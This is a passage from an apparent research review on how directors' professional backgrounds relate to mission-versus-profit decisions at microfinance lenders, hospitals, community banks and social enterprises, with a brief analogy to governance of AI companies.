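Researchers in East Africa have collected data from directors themselves instead of relying on rating reports, with conflicting results. Mori and Olomi surveyed 337 directors in Kenya and Tanzania and found that less educated, female and local directors were associated with better financial and social performance. They had expected the opposite for education. Because directors of the same lender share its performance results, the sample provides much less independent evidence than 337 lenders would.

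Two years later, *Directors' Diversity and Board Performance* (Mori, 2014) surveyed 105 directors at 63 lenders in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. This time, more education was associated with better board performance, and gender made no detectable difference. The study measured performance by how well the board monitored management and provided resources, not by how the lender performed. Educated directors could therefore run better board meetings at lenders that reach fewer poor people.

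The evidence on foreign directors conflicts more directly. The earlier result favored local directors, but Mori, Gholersorkhi and colleagues (2015), in *Board Composition and Social Performance of Microfinance Institutions*, found better outreach at East African lenders with more international directors, as well as at those with more women and more independent directors. "International" may be too broad a label, since it covers both a German development banker and a Ugandan-trained public health worker from Canada without indicating which of them would prefer smaller loans.

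Mori, Randøy and Golesorkhi (2013) studied 63 East African lenders in *Determinants of Board Structure in Microfinance Institutions*. They found that boards were smaller and less independent where founders were present, and larger where lenders were regulated or under international influence. Founders, regulators and foreign backers could therefore have shaped both the boards and the lenders' outreach.

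### Founders and their families in Bangladesh

The strongest data come from Bangladesh, where lenders must give the regulator information about their directors to obtain a license. Hossain and colleagues used these records to study 735 NGO lenders from 2007 to 2017, with 5,531 annual observations. They asked whether lenders served the poor less well when founders, or founders with relatives on the board, held more seats. Founder status doesn't identify a director's professional background, because a founder could have come from any profession.

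The typical board had seven or eight members. The results imply that lenders where founders held about two more seats had roughly 1,500 fewer borrowers, where the average was 34,000. Their average loan was about $5 larger, on a base of about $125, and their return on equity was about one percentage point higher. For founders with relatives on the board, the results for borrowers and loan size were similar, but return on equity did not differ significantly.

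Fewer borrowers and larger loans are nearly the same result in Hossain and colleagues' study, though the researchers treat them as evidence on two kinds of outreach. They compared lenders with equal loan portfolios, and a portfolio is the number of borrowers multiplied by the average loan. A lender with 5% fewer borrowers must therefore have loans about 5% larger. The coefficients for founders are accordingly similar in size and opposite in sign, at −0.092 for the logarithm of borrowers and +0.082 for the logarithm of the average loan.

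The direction of the loan-size result also depends on comparing lenders with equal portfolios. In the raw data, lenders with more founders on the board made slightly smaller loans, but they were also smaller organizations, and small lenders tend to make small loans. An analyst who knows the portfolio size would be right to adjust for it, but an investor who looks only at the board would get the direction wrong.

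Hossain and colleagues suggest that founders put in their own money and want to protect it. This explanation is odd for NGOs, which normally cannot distribute profits to their founders, although founders may still worry about repaying the people they persuaded to lend. The relationship held when the researchers used a statistical technique to reduce the risk of reverse causation. That technique builds its instruments from patterns in the existing data, so it provides weaker evidence than cases where a board seat changed hands because of a death or a new law.

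### Women directors and two unused records of careers

Bouslah and colleagues measured gender and used a broader outcome than outreach. They started with 2,293 lenders in 116 countries from 2010 to 2018, but missing data reduced the main analysis to 1,155 annual observations of 362 lenders. The outcome combined more than 120 indicators of a lender's policies, such as whether it tried to prevent clients from taking on too much debt. The researchers ranked lenders by their totals and scored each from 1 to 4, with 0 for lenders that reported nothing. More than half of the observations in the full dataset scored 0, but the results were similar without the lenders that had not reported.

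Lenders with more women directors scored higher overall, especially on products and the environment. The coefficient of 0.57 is the difference between a board with no women and one made up entirely of women. One more woman on a board of seven corresponds to a small rise of about 0.08 standard deviations on the scale underlying the scores.

The overall effect was no longer significant when Bouslah and colleagues adjusted for the possibility that better lenders attract women directors. They used women's share of each country's labor force to predict which boards would have at least three women. The result for products also disappeared, while results for social goals, governance and client protection became significant. So the areas where women directors seem to matter depend on the method. The adjustment may also be unreliable, because lenders in countries where more women work may treat women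 clients differently whoever is on the board.

Two of these datasets contain information on directors' careers that the researchers used for other purposes. Bouslah and colleagues' outcome score includes a governance indicator for whether any board member has education or work experience in social performance, the industry's term for serving its social goals. This is a direct, if crude, measure of mission expertise. They counted it as part of being a responsible lender, so their analysis cannot show whether lenders with such a director went on to behave differently. Anyone with the original data could remove the indicator from the score and test it as a predictor.

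The Bangladeshi records could support a better test. Hossain and colleagues checked each director's CV to identify relatives. The same CVs should show which directors had been bankers, teachers or aid workers, at hundreds of lenders over as long as eleven years. Bangladesh's rules also bar directors from serving more than three consecutive terms, so some directors should leave on a schedule unrelated to the lender's plans. A researcher could compare average loan sizes, especially for first loans to new clients, before and after the term limit forced a banker off the board. The board would still choose the successor, but it would not have chosen when the banker left.

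## Statistics on hospital and community bank boards

Researchers who study hospitals and banks have recorded directors' occupations, which microfinance researchers mostly did not. Hospitals also have a clear conflict between mission and profit, because treating a patient who cannot pay loses money. The conflict is harder to study in banks, because most of the research measures how much risk a bank took, and too much risk can ruin the bank's owners as well as the community.

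### Officials and physicians on California hospital boards

More than half of American hospitals are nonprofits. They get tax exemptions in exchange for helping needy patients, but, as Kessler (2023) points out, they decide for themselves how much to spend on charity care. If directors' careers affect how generous a hospital is, the effect should be visible at these hospitals.

Ge Bai, of Johns Hopkins University, studied this question at private hospitals in California, both nonprofit and for-profit. Bai excluded government hospitals, which have to serve poor patients whatever their boards prefer, and measured social performance by spending on charity care and other community benefits.

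Hospitals bill at list prices that few patients pay, so billed amounts overstate what free care costs. The usual correction is to multiply those amounts by a cost-to-charge ratio, which Bai defined as operating expense divided by the sum of gross patient revenue and other operating revenue. A hospital with $200 million of expenses and $800 million of billed revenue has a ratio of 0.25, so $4 million of free care at list prices cost it about $1 million. Hospitals differ in whether they record an unpaid bill as charity or as bad debt. Bai cites evidence from Massachusetts that patients in the two categories had similar incomes on average, so the accounting label doesn't reliably identify who got help.

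The results differed sharply between the two kinds of hospital.

| Boards with more | For-profit hospitals | Nonprofit hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government officials | Worse social performance | Better social performance |
| Physicians | Better social performance | No significant link |
| Directors of any kind | Worse social performance | Better social performance |

We can only guess why the same occupation would have opposite effects. A nonprofit hospital gets its tax exemption from the government, and officials on its board may think it owes charity care in return. At a for-profit hospital, the stockholders have reason to choose officials for their contacts, and a hospital with good contacts may be under less pressure to win public favor by treating people for free. Both explanations rest on the assumption, which seems sound, that a hospital's owners influence which officials join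 its board and what they do there.

Physicians provide a good deal of free care, worth roughly $3 billion in 2004, and may bring that habit to for-profit boards whose other members lack it. On a nonprofit board, other directors may already favor charity care, so adding a physician would change less.

The contrast between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals is better supported for officials than for physicians, because the two links for officials ran in opposite directions. For physicians, Bai found a significant link in only one group, which can happen by chance even when the true effects are equal. Suppose one more physician on the board is associated with a gain of 4 points at for-profit hospitals and 2 points at nonprofits, each with a standard error of 1.5. Only the first gain is significant, but the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of about 2.1, which is easily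 compatible with no difference.

Pooling the two kinds of hospital could hide the officials' effect completely, because the opposite links would cancel out. The findings are also hard to apply to a benefit corporation, which combines features of both legal forms, because Bai's results don't indicate whether the link there would be positive or negative.

Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in *Control Without Ownership*, found that nonprofit hospitals have larger boards than for-profit ones, with more employees, less industry expertise and weaker incentives. An official on a nonprofit board therefore works with different colleagues, and under different law, than an official on a for-profit board.

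### A null result, and the limits of physicians' influence

A later study of California's nonprofit hospitals found much less. In *The effect of directors' professional background on financial and philanthropic performance*, Wang followed 215 hospitals from 2007 to 2012. Wang expected directors' professions to predict both finances and charitable work, but found only that hospitals with more directors from religious careers had weaker finances, and that this difference was smaller where competition was strong. Wang did not find that these hospitals did more charitable work, so the study does not show that they earned less because they gave more away.

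Given Wang's null result, an analyst shouldn't expect to predict a nonprofit hospital's charity care from its directors' professions. The result doesn't refute Bai, because boards change slowly and six years may include few changes that could reveal an effect.

Physicians may also be too few to sway many boards. Emerson (2023) reports, in *Most board members at the nation's top hospitals have no healthcare background*, that fewer than 15% of board members at these hospitals have a background in health care and more than half come from finance or business services. Directors from health care may not use their influence. Ibrahim, Angelidis and Howard, in *Extent Of Director Involvement In The Strategic Management Process*, surveyed 224 directors of 19 hospitals and found that those from health care were less involved in most areas of strategy, especially broad questions that cut across departments.

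*Board composition and financial performance in major hospitals* (2010) covers the 100 largest American nonprofit hospitals. The better financial performers had a larger share of physician directors. Physicians may know which services a hospital can run well, or prosperous hospitals may attract prominent physicians. In either case, physician directors do not necessarily favor the mission at the expense of income.

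A director's role may matter as much as their profession. *Non-Profit Hospital Governance, Conduct, and CEO Pay* compares nonprofit hospitals that have their chief executive on the board with those that don't. The sample covers 1,744 hospitals between 2018 and 2022, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Hospitals with the chief executive on the board had higher prices, operating margins and chief executive pay. They also tended to have somewhat better quality and to serve fewer low-income patients, but those links were weaker. On this evidence, whether the chief executive has a board seat is at least as informative about a nonprofit hospital's commercial leanings as directors' former careers, and it is just as easy to observe.

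### Bank founders and "hot money"

American community banks are hybrids too, since they seek profits and also exist to serve local savers and borrowers. John Almandoz, of IESE Business School in Spain, has studied them in three papers. The most relevant, *Founding Teams as Carriers of Competing Logics* (2014), used records of 225 local banks founded between 2006 and 2009 and interviews with 73 bank founders. According to IESE Insight's *Risk-taking by banks*, 420 such banks opened in that period, and the records ran to more than 2,100 documents.

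Almandoz examined whether founders brought a financial or a community logic to the new bank. Founders with financial careers, such as investment bankers, accountants and insurance providers, counted towards the financial logic. Those who belonged to many voluntary associations, such as the Red Cross, the Boy Scouts or a country club, counted towards the community logic.

The financial measure records people's careers, while the community measure records what they did outside work. An accountant who volunteers for the Red Cross and several other groups could count towards both. Only the financial half of the study tests professional background as defined here, but the community half suggests that looking only at careers may miss useful information in the same biographies.

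The outcome was each bank's use of brokered deposits, money that comes through outside brokerage firms instead of from the bank's own customers. A new bank that attracts $10 million a year from local savers needs ten years to reach $100 million, while a broker might supply that much in weeks. But brokered savers have no tie to the bank and will leave when another bank offers more. Because the bank has tied up their money in loans that last years, in a downturn it must pay far more to keep the deposits or sell its loans at a loss. Bankers call such deposits "hot money", and regulators treat heavy use of them as a warning sign.

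A bank's use of brokered deposits is also a sign of its purpose. Founders with financial backgrounds often saw the bank as an investment, which returned the most if it quickly grew large enough to sell. Founders with more community ties preferred to build up local deposits and run the bank for the long term. As expected, Almandoz found that banks used brokered deposits more when the founding team had more of a background in finance, and less when it was more involved in the community.

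However, Almandoz could show this only for larger founding teams. The paper's explanation is that each person in a team of 12 feels less responsible for the result and tends to act as people expect a banker or a civic leader to act, whereas personal judgment counts for more in a team of seven.

Arithmetic accounts for part of the pattern. In the earlier voting example, a board of seven commercial directors was 58 points more likely to approve the profitable proposal than a board of seven mission directors. With 12 members and ties broken by a coin toss, the chances of approval are 92% and 25%, a gap of about 68 points. Individual differences average out more in larger groups, so their members' shared leanings show more clearly. But the gap for seven is still large, so arithmetic alone can't explain why the link faded in small teams. Either Almandoz's explanation also applies, or there was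 too little data from the small teams to detect the link.

Selection is a serious concern because founders choose one another. Someone who plans to build a bank fast and sell it will recruit financiers and intend from the start to use brokered deposits. Even then, outsiders could have treated the founders' careers as a warning sign.

### Why mixed teams worked in calm times and split in turbulent ones

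The banks in that sample had all opened. In *Arriving at the Starting Line*, Almandoz (2012) studied the earlier stage, when founding teams had to raise money and satisfy regulators. Data on the founders' backgrounds came from bank charter applications, and more than 60 interviews helped explain the results.

Founding teams with more financial experience were more likely to dissolve, and those with stronger community ties were more likely to open their bank. Interviews suggested that motivation explained the difference. Financiers had other opportunities and held back until success looked likely. A consultant quoted in IESE Insight's *Too many financial experts may be bad for community banking* said, "Bankers are always the last people to the party". The chairman of a failing group complained that everyone except the bankers had put up money. Community leaders had local reputations at stake,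 and their contacts helped them find investors.

Teams strong in both logics did well in stable periods and badly in turbulent ones. Two chief executives said this was because in calm times a team only had to carry out a plan that everyone had approved, but when opportunities, threats or results departed from the plan, the members had to decide what the bank was for. For example, a team might agree to raise $15 million and lend to local shops without noticing that its members have different goals. If land prices then collapse and only $8 million arrives, the financiers may want to stop, while the local leaders want to open a smaller bank.

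This is a faultline, and it helps explain why board composition could seem unimportant for years and then matter a great deal. An analyst who tested a mixed board's record in a stable period would conclude that the board worked well, but that conclusion would hold only until conditions changed.

The 2012 results bear more on conflict within the team than on which goal takes priority, because opening a bank doesn't show that the team put mission before profit. They also complicate the study of brokered deposits. Many finance-heavy teams dissolved before opening, so the ones in the later sample were unusual. The sample understates financiers' general tendency to take risks if these teams survived because their financiers cared about the town, and overstates it if they survived because they had the boldest plans for growth.

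### When banking experts raised the chance of failure

In the third and largest study, *When Experts Become Liabilities*, Almandoz and Tilcsik (2016) tracked the boards of 1,307 local banks from 1996 to 2012, a period with two recessions. They counted directors as domain experts if their main professional experience was in banking, which is very close to the definition of professional background used here. The average board had ten members, and most boards had at least two banking experts.

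Across all the banks, the share of experts on the board had no clear relationship with survival. But at banks facing great uncertainty, a larger share of experts was associated with a higher chance of failure. *Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016) lists three sources of this uncertainty: rapid asset growth, unusual loan markets with varied clients, and intense local competition.

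Studies that look only at averages can easily miss an effect that occurs only under uncertain conditions. Suppose one bank in ten faces great uncertainty, and an expert-heavy board raises that bank's chance of failure from 4% to 8% but makes no difference at other banks. Across all banks, the increase is only 0.4 percentage points, which few studies could detect.

Almandoz and Tilcsik also separated expertise from diversity. A common diversity index is the chance that two directors picked at random, with repeats allowed, come from different professions. For a board with five bankers, three lawyers and two physicians, this is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62. A board with two bankers, five lawyers and three physicians has the same score but less than half as many banking experts. The link between experts and failure remained after the researchers controlled for diversity.

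They propose three mechanisms, based on interviews with bank directors, chief executives, regulators and consultants:

- **Entrenchment.** Long experience gives people fixed ways of seeing a problem. That saves time when conditions are familiar, but a banker who learned to judge construction loans in a rising market may keep using the same rules after the market turns.
- **Overconfidence.** Experts trusted their ability to rescue a risky loan, and one believed that "almost every deal is doable". Directors from other professions asked for fuller explanations before they agreed.
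- **Muted dissent.** Other directors deferred to the experts, and experts avoided embarrassing each other. The chief executive of a bank with few experts told the authors that nobody there was afraid to object, in an interview that IESE Insight's *Listen to the non-experts* quotes.

Interviews can show that directors believe these mechanisms operate, but failure statistics can't show which one was responsible. The first two have some outside support. *Opening the Black Box of Upper Echelons* reports that, under uncertainty, individual financial experts processed information worse than people without that expertise. If the main problem is that experts keep other directors from voicing disagreement, though, even an expert with perfect judgment could weaken a board.

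The longitudinal design doesn't establish the direction of causation. The researchers adjusted for banks' different propensities to have expert-heavy boards, but only using characteristics they could measure. A bank whose owners privately know that its loans are going bad may recruit bankers to fix them, and then fail anyway. Rapid growth is also partly the board's decision. If bankers push for growth, comparing banks that grew equally fast leaves out part of the bankers' effect.

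### Financial experts at larger banks before 2008

After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, many reformers argued that bank boards had lacked financial expertise. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010) tested this in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, using a sample of 193 to 322 American financial institutions in each year from 2003 to 2008. All had more than $1 billion in assets, and most were commercial banks.

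They looked only at independent directors and defined financial experts broadly, including executives of banks and other financial firms, finance officers of nonfinancial companies, professional investors, and professors of finance or related subjects. Even under this definition, only about a quarter of independent directors were experts. At JP Morgan Chase in 2006, two of the 12 independent directors qualified. The others included the president of a natural history museum.

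The average board had about nine independent directors. The table uses the paper's coefficients to show the difference associated with having one more financial expert among those nine. "Large" means above the sample median of roughly $3 billion in assets, and "n.s." means not significant at the 10% level.

| Outcome, in percentage points | All institutions | Large institutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
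| Daily volatility of the stock, 2003–2006 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Tier 1 capital ratio, 2006 (commercial banks) | −0.12 (n.s.) | −0.20 |
| Real estate loans as a share of assets, 2006 (commercial banks) | −0.2 (n.s.) | −0.2 (n.s.) |
| Stock return, 2006 | +1.5 | +0.6 (n.s.) |
| Stock return, 2007–2008 | −3.1 | −5.3 |
| Stock return, 2007–2008, also controlling for loans, deposits and mortgage securities | −1.7 (n.s.) | −4.2 |

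Tier 1 capital is the core cushion that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or their insurer do. Large banks with more experts had thinner cushions and more volatile stocks, and they lost more in the crisis. The differences in risk were small. One more expert at a large bank was associated with a rise in volatility of about a fiftieth of the pre-crisis average, which was about 1.6% a day. The difference in crisis returns was larger, but still modest compared with the sample's average loss of 40%.

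Having experts on the board was not associated with more real estate lending, even though such lending was strongly linked to losses in the crisis. The researchers suggest that boards may have more influence over how a bank finances itself than over which loans it makes. If so, a study of directors should focus on decisions that come before the board.

One explanation for the extra risk is that financial experts understood how it could benefit stockholders. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and owes $90 million to insured depositors. It can make safe loans that will be worth $102 million, or risky ones with an equal chance of ending up at $115 million or $80 million. The risky loans are worth less on average, $97.5 million, but stockholders keep $25 million if those loans succeed and nothing if they fail. That averages $12.5 million, compared with $12 million from the safe loans.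 If the risky loans fail, the deposit insurer pays the missing $10 million. A director who can follow this calculation and takes the duty to stockholders seriously has a reason to prefer the risky loans.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2011) offer another possibility, that experts accept complex risks because they find them familiar. This is closer to the overconfidence that Almandoz and Tilcsik describe. The two explanations imply different remedies. Having stockholders put more of their own capital at stake would discourage deliberate gambling but do little to curb overconfidence.

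*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, published by Minton, Taillard and Williamson in 2014, rules out the possibility that powerful chief executives drove the results by choosing experts to rubber-stamp a risky strategy. According to the working paper, however, a bank's general appetite for risk could explain both its choice of directors and its losses. Boards changed too little for the researchers to compare the same bank before and after an expert joined.

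### Why other studies of bankers found the opposite

Several researchers have found that financial experience made banks safer. Fernandes and Fich (2009) examined 398 American banks and linked outside directors' financial experience, measured as average years in banking, to better stock returns during the crisis, fewer failures and smaller bailouts. In the sample of Minton and colleagues, commercial and investment bankers made up only 18% of the financial experts, and many of the rest had never worked in a bank. Two researchers reporting on "financial expertise" may therefore be describing mostly different people.

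German banks also fit the reformers' view. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) note that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less on average in the crisis. The boards of many public-sector banks did not understand the complex products their banks had bought, and several of those banks did disastrously. Public ownership did not protect them, even though they had no private stockholders who might have wanted them to take big risks.

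The findings conflict most sharply on capital. In *Board Financial Expertise and the Capital Decisions of US Banks*, Gilani, Keasey and Vallascas studied 572 listed banks from 2001 to 2014. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors aimed for higher capital ratios and rebuilt their capital faster after falling below target. Minton and colleagues had earlier found lower capital ratios at large banks with more financial experts.

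Different conditions may explain why the studies disagree. Minton and colleagues took their capital figures from the end of 2006, when markets rewarded risk. Gilani and colleagues used data that included the crisis and the tighter regulation that followed. They found that experts favored higher capital more strongly when regulators watched the bank more closely, and when the experts still worked in finance or sat on more than one financial company's board. A working banker may lose future jobs and board seats if regulators blame them for a failure. So the same training could help a director either exploit a government guarantee or build up capital, depending on what the bank's stockholders and regulators reward.

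Directors who are loyal to their community are not always cautious either. *Profit for the common good* tells the history of ebh, a Danish bank whose directors were trusted local people with little financial knowledge. The bank grew fast and took high risks while acting as a local benefactor. A wish to revive the local economy can be a reason to lend too much, although Almandoz's results might suggest that such a board would be cautious.

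Given these contradictions, *Boards of Banks (2026)* fairly states that "We currently know little about boards of banks". Regulators blamed Silicon Valley Bank's board after the bank collapsed in 2023, as they had blamed other boards after 2008, but the research does not support a general rule that adding or removing bankers makes a bank safer.

### How far bank risk resembles a safety decision

An AI company that releases a model before checking it thoroughly takes the same kind of risk as a bank that funds fast growth with hot money. Both accept possible later harm, some of it to outsiders, for a quick and fairly certain gain. The three sources of uncertainty that Almandoz and Tilcsik identify (rapid growth, unfamiliar markets and strong competition) also describe the business of building advanced AI rather well.

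But a bank's failure also hurts its stockholders, so even a director who cares only about profit would want to avoid it. A failed bank's board may have misjudged the risk without ever choosing profit over the community. Failure is therefore weak evidence about how boards handle conflicts between mission and profit. Low capital is better evidence, because deposit insurance shifts part of the loss onto outsiders. Free hospital care is better still, because the patient gains what the hospital gives up. Bank failures are a reasonable comparison for an AI company's unsafe release if the release would mainly damage the company's own reputation and sales, but the hospital results are closer if other people would bear most of the harm. In the hospital results, the effect of a director's occupation depended on who owned the hospital.

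Bankers on a bank's board also have both a finance background and expertise in the organization's own business, two traits that are separate elsewhere. Either could explain why Almandoz and Tilcsik find that bankers raise the chance of failure. The mechanisms they propose all concern expertise in the business, and at an AI company the people with that expertise are machine-learning researchers and engineers. Taken at face value, their results suggest that a board full of AI experts is risky. Such experts may be sure they can manage a dangerous system, and the other directors may hesitate to challenge them. An analyst who counted only the financiers on such a board would miss this risk.

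## Case studies of social enterprises and benefit corporations

Hospital and bank records show who sat on a board and what the organization did afterwards, but not what happened in the boardroom. Researchers can learn some of this by interviewing directors and managers. Most who have done so studied social enterprises, businesses that exist to tackle a social problem, and particularly one type that is common in Europe.

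### French firms that hire people shut out of work

A work-integration firm hires people whom other employers turn away, such as recovering addicts, people with disabilities and the long-term unemployed. It trains and counsels them while they produce goods or services for sale, and aims to move them into ordinary jobs. Mission and income can conflict every week, because a worker who has become quick and reliable earns the firm money, but the mission is to help that worker leave and give the place to someone slower.

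*Keeping an Eye on Two Goals* (Pache, Battilana and Spencer, 2018) compared eight social enterprises in France. Firms whose directors and top managers included people from both social and commercial backgrounds were more likely to pay steady attention to both their social and commercial goals. They were also more likely to have a governance crisis, a conflict that absorbed so much of the leaders' attention that they neglected those goals. *Managing Attentional Challenges in Social Enterprises* (Pache, Battilana and Spencer, 2019) reported the same pattern for board members alone.

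Eight firms are too few to show how strong the pattern is. Suppose four of the eight had mixed boards and four considered both mission and profit. If these were the same four firms, a match that close would occur by chance one time in 70. If only three of the four firms with mixed boards considered both goals, along with one of the other four, a match at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in four.

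Some mixed boards in the 2019 paper avoided crises by giving one side a stable majority of the decision rights, while a board member made sure the majority understood the minority's view and took it into account. *An Integrative Model of Hybrid Governance* (Pache, Battilana and Spencer, 2023) examines five work-integration firms, all with mixed boards. It emphasizes rules that guarantee seats to both sides and prevent large shifts in the board's make-up. It also describes two kinds of work by board leaders. Enculturation narrows the gap between directors from different fields, for example by taking them to see the firm's work, and bridging keeps the board and senior managers aligned.

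In Pache and Zicari's interview *The Tightrope of Hybridity*, Pache explains why the rules need to be written down. If nothing protects board seats, one side can win a dispute by removing the other, which is how Pache interprets OpenAI's 2023 crisis.

In the earlier voting example, guaranteeing each side at least two of the seven seats would narrow the range of possible approval rates from 29–87% to 47–75%. This would limit how much the board's decisions could shift when membership changes, though either side could still win. It would also make the board's make-up less useful for forecasting, because the make-up couldn't change enough to give much warning.

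### How one chair kept the peace

IDEES is a French work-integration firm that supplies temporary workers. Like OpenAI, it has a nonprofit board that governs a commercial business. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes how its chair, Pierre Choux, handled a board with both kinds of director.

Suppose a warehouse offers IDEES a year-long contract for 30 workers if most of them have experience. A director from business may see a year of steady income, while a director from social services may see 30 jobs going to the people who need them least. If they discover this disagreement at the board meeting, each may conclude that the other doesn't care about the firm.

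Choux's routine made such a surprise less likely. He met directors individually between board meetings to discuss urgent matters and update them on social and commercial results. He explained each group's view to the other and argued for it. Senior managers presented strategic projects to the board themselves, and Choux later went through the minutes with the executive team. The directors often had dinner together after meetings.

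Such conversations can change votes when directors have overlooked something. If directors disagree about what the firm is for, the chair can keep the argument civil but can't resolve it.

The method gives the chair a good deal of power, since a go-between can present one side's case better than the other's. It is also hard to know how much credit Choux deserves, because directors who disagree only mildly would make any chair look skilful. To find out, a researcher would have to follow the same board under a chair who did not use the method.

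Pache has also seen hybrids alternate between their goals, putting one first for a few years, often after a crisis, and then the other. She considers this workable but not ideal. Researchers who measure mission drift over a short period can mistake a temporary commercial phase for the start of a lasting shift.

### Boards with the same mix but different splits

Disagreement can divide a board into camps when several differences among its directors line up, forming a faultline. Two boards of eight might each have four directors from business and four from the social sector, four men and four women, and four people over 60 and four under. On the first board, all the business directors are men over 60 and all the social-sector directors are women under 60, so the differences form a faultline. On the second, each of the eight possible combinations of background, gender and age occurs once, so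 the differences don't line up.

One common way to measure a faultline is to find the split into two camps that accounts for the largest share of the differences among members. On the first board that share is 100%, because everyone within a camp is identical on these traits. On the second it is a third, because a split by career accounts only for the differences in career. Counting only careers would give the two boards the same score.

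In *When Stakeholder Representation Leads to Faultlines*, Crucke and Knockaert (2016) studied faultlines, or divisions between subgroups, on the boards of social enterprises. They measured faultlines using the group each director represented, age and gender, but not career. Boards with stronger faultlines were less effective at advising managers and helping to set strategy. Disagreements about the board's work explained at least part of this link, which was weaker where the organization had clear, shared goals.

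This doesn't show whether mission or profit takes priority when a board splits. A divided board that gives little advice may leave the decision to the chief executive, and then neither side's background would predict the outcome.

*Stakeholder Knowledge and Behavioral Integration in Boards of Social Enterprises* uses a survey of 182 social enterprises in Flanders, Belgium, to compare boards by how much their directors knew about groups such as clients, funders and customers. More knowledgeable boards were more active in giving advice and making decisions, especially if they worked together as a team. Enterprises with more active boards tended to hire more disadvantaged people, but did not tend to have better finances.

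The chief executive of each enterprise described both the board and the hiring, while the financial data came from public accounts. A chief executive who feels good about the enterprise may rate both highly, and that alone could explain why only the hiring result was significant. Knowing clients is also different from having spent a career helping them, though the knowledge may matter more. A banker who has volunteered at a shelter for 20 years may know its clients better than a charity's former head of marketing.

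### A small link in Italy

*Social or Commercial?* (Ramus, La Cara and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing the effect of directors' occupations. The researchers surveyed the general directors, or top managers, of 139 Italian work-integration firms about the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when more people needed these firms' help and customers wanted lower prices.

The managers listed the kinds of new products, processes and partnerships their firms had adopted from 2010 to 2012. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much each kind had affected social and commercial performance. The researchers averaged the ratings and subtracted the commercial score from the social one, so a positive number means the changes mainly served the mission. The average difference was −0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.69.

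Ramus and colleagues subtracted the percentage of each board's directors in business occupations from the percentage in social occupations. Firms with more socially weighted boards made changes that leaned more towards the mission. The link was statistically significant but small, with a printed coefficient of 0.00. The paper describes its coefficients as standardized, but a standardized coefficient that close to zero could not be significant in a sample of 139. It is more likely the change in the outcome score for each percentage point of difference between the two groups of directors, in which case it must be below 0.005.

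On a board of seven, replacing a business director with a social one changes that difference by about 29 percentage points, which would raise the score by at most 0.14, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. One extra point of pressure from social groups outside the firm, relative to commercial ones, was associated with a rise of 0.11. Replacing one director may therefore matter about as much as a modest change in outside pressure, or much less.

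Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the top manager's own background, nonprofit or for-profit, had no significant link with the score. This fits the American research in which the apparent effect of a new chief executive's experience disappeared once the analysis included the board's experience.

Several features of the survey make the board result less convincing. The same manager described the board and judged the changes, so a manager who saw the firm as mainly social might have skewed both answers that way. The survey recorded directors' current occupations, including jobs inside the firm, so a counselor employed there would count as a social director. A firm could also adopt a program that helps clients without being willing to turn down income to protect them. The result suggests that the mix of directors is related to a firm's priorities, but it can't show how those directors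 would vote when mission and profit conflict.

### Businesspeople who opposed commercial loans

*Getting Down to Business* (Curran and Ozcan, 2024), a study of 18 British charities, is the clearest challenge to the idea that directors with commercial backgrounds push for commercial choices. The charities could all take out social finance, a loan that works much like an ordinary commercial one but also requires the borrower to show measurable social results. A charity normally has to sell something to repay it. Grants and donations were falling, so many charities needed the money.

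At 16 of the charities, the executives saw these loans as an opportunity. They all had some commercial training or experience as well as knowledge of charities. The executives at the other two had spent their whole careers in charities and did not consider borrowing. Among executives, then, career background was related to the choice in the expected way.

The trustees, who are a charity's directors, behaved less predictably. Executives expected trustees from social careers to object and those from business to help, but many of the businesspeople objected too. The chair of a disability charity had run one of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, and the charity's chief executive said the chair would have taken far more risk in business. The chair explained that "the rules of the game are different". Shareholders know they may lose money, but a charity that loses donors' money on a commercial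 venture can expect a scandal. An investment banker on another board worried about the charity's reserves and reputation, and its chief executive complained that businesspeople could be "worse than people who have not worked in the commercial sector".

Curran and Ozcan conclude that these trustees used one way of thinking at work and another at the charity. They argue that trustees did this because they saw themselves as guardians of the charity's money, a view that official descriptions of the job encouraged. The position a person held changed what their training led them to do, as it did for finance-trained chief executives and directors at large American companies.

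Most of this evidence comes from executives who wanted the loans, and an executive whose plan has stalled may exaggerate how timid the board is. The researchers interviewed trustees at only three of the charities. The need for money also mattered. Of the 12 boards that did not immediately support the idea, six only discussed it in theory. The other six, which considered it seriously, needed funds more urgently and had more experience of working under contract.

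Ten charities went on to pursue a loan, including four whose boards had supported the idea from the start. Executives rewrote what they expected of trustees, recruited people with specific business skills and, at eight of the ten, introduced training in subjects such as commercial investment. Some trustees who disliked the new direction left. Eight charities eventually took out loans.

Curran and Ozcan classified the trustees by career in 2016 and again in 2021. The table covers the nine charities with complete figures. The two disability charities never took a loan, though both expanded their commercial work with other money.

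| Charity | Commercial trustees, 2016 | Commercial trustees, 2021 | Change in revenue, 2017–21 | Change in charitable spending, 2017–21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disability A | 30% | 50% | 0% | +1% |
| Disability B | 23% | 50% | −15% | −16% |
| Community | 30% | 57% | +28% | 0% |
| Homelessness B | 70% | 70% | +20% | +28% |
| Homelessness C | 21% | 35% | +14% | +32% |
| Mental health | 30% | 50% | +86% | +79% |
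| Children's | 50% | 70% | +76% | +73% |
| Environmental | 25% | 64% | +68% | +92% |
| Sanitation | 30% | 50% | +381% | +1,210% |

The average share of trustees with purely commercial careers rose from 34% to 55%. At several charities, this rise was more a result of the commercial strategy than a cause of it. Interviews showed that executives chose the strategy first and then looked for trustees who would support it. Someone who only compared the boards in 2021 with the charities' growing commercial income would miss this selection effect and might conclude that businesspeople had caused the change.

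The shift was also a poor sign of mission drift. Boards shifted toward commercial trustees at eight of the nine charities, but charitable spending fell at only one of them, where revenue had fallen by about as much. The community charity looks most like a case of drift, since its revenue grew by 28% while its charitable spending stayed flat. Spending is a rough measure of drift, though, because a charity can spend more on easier cases.

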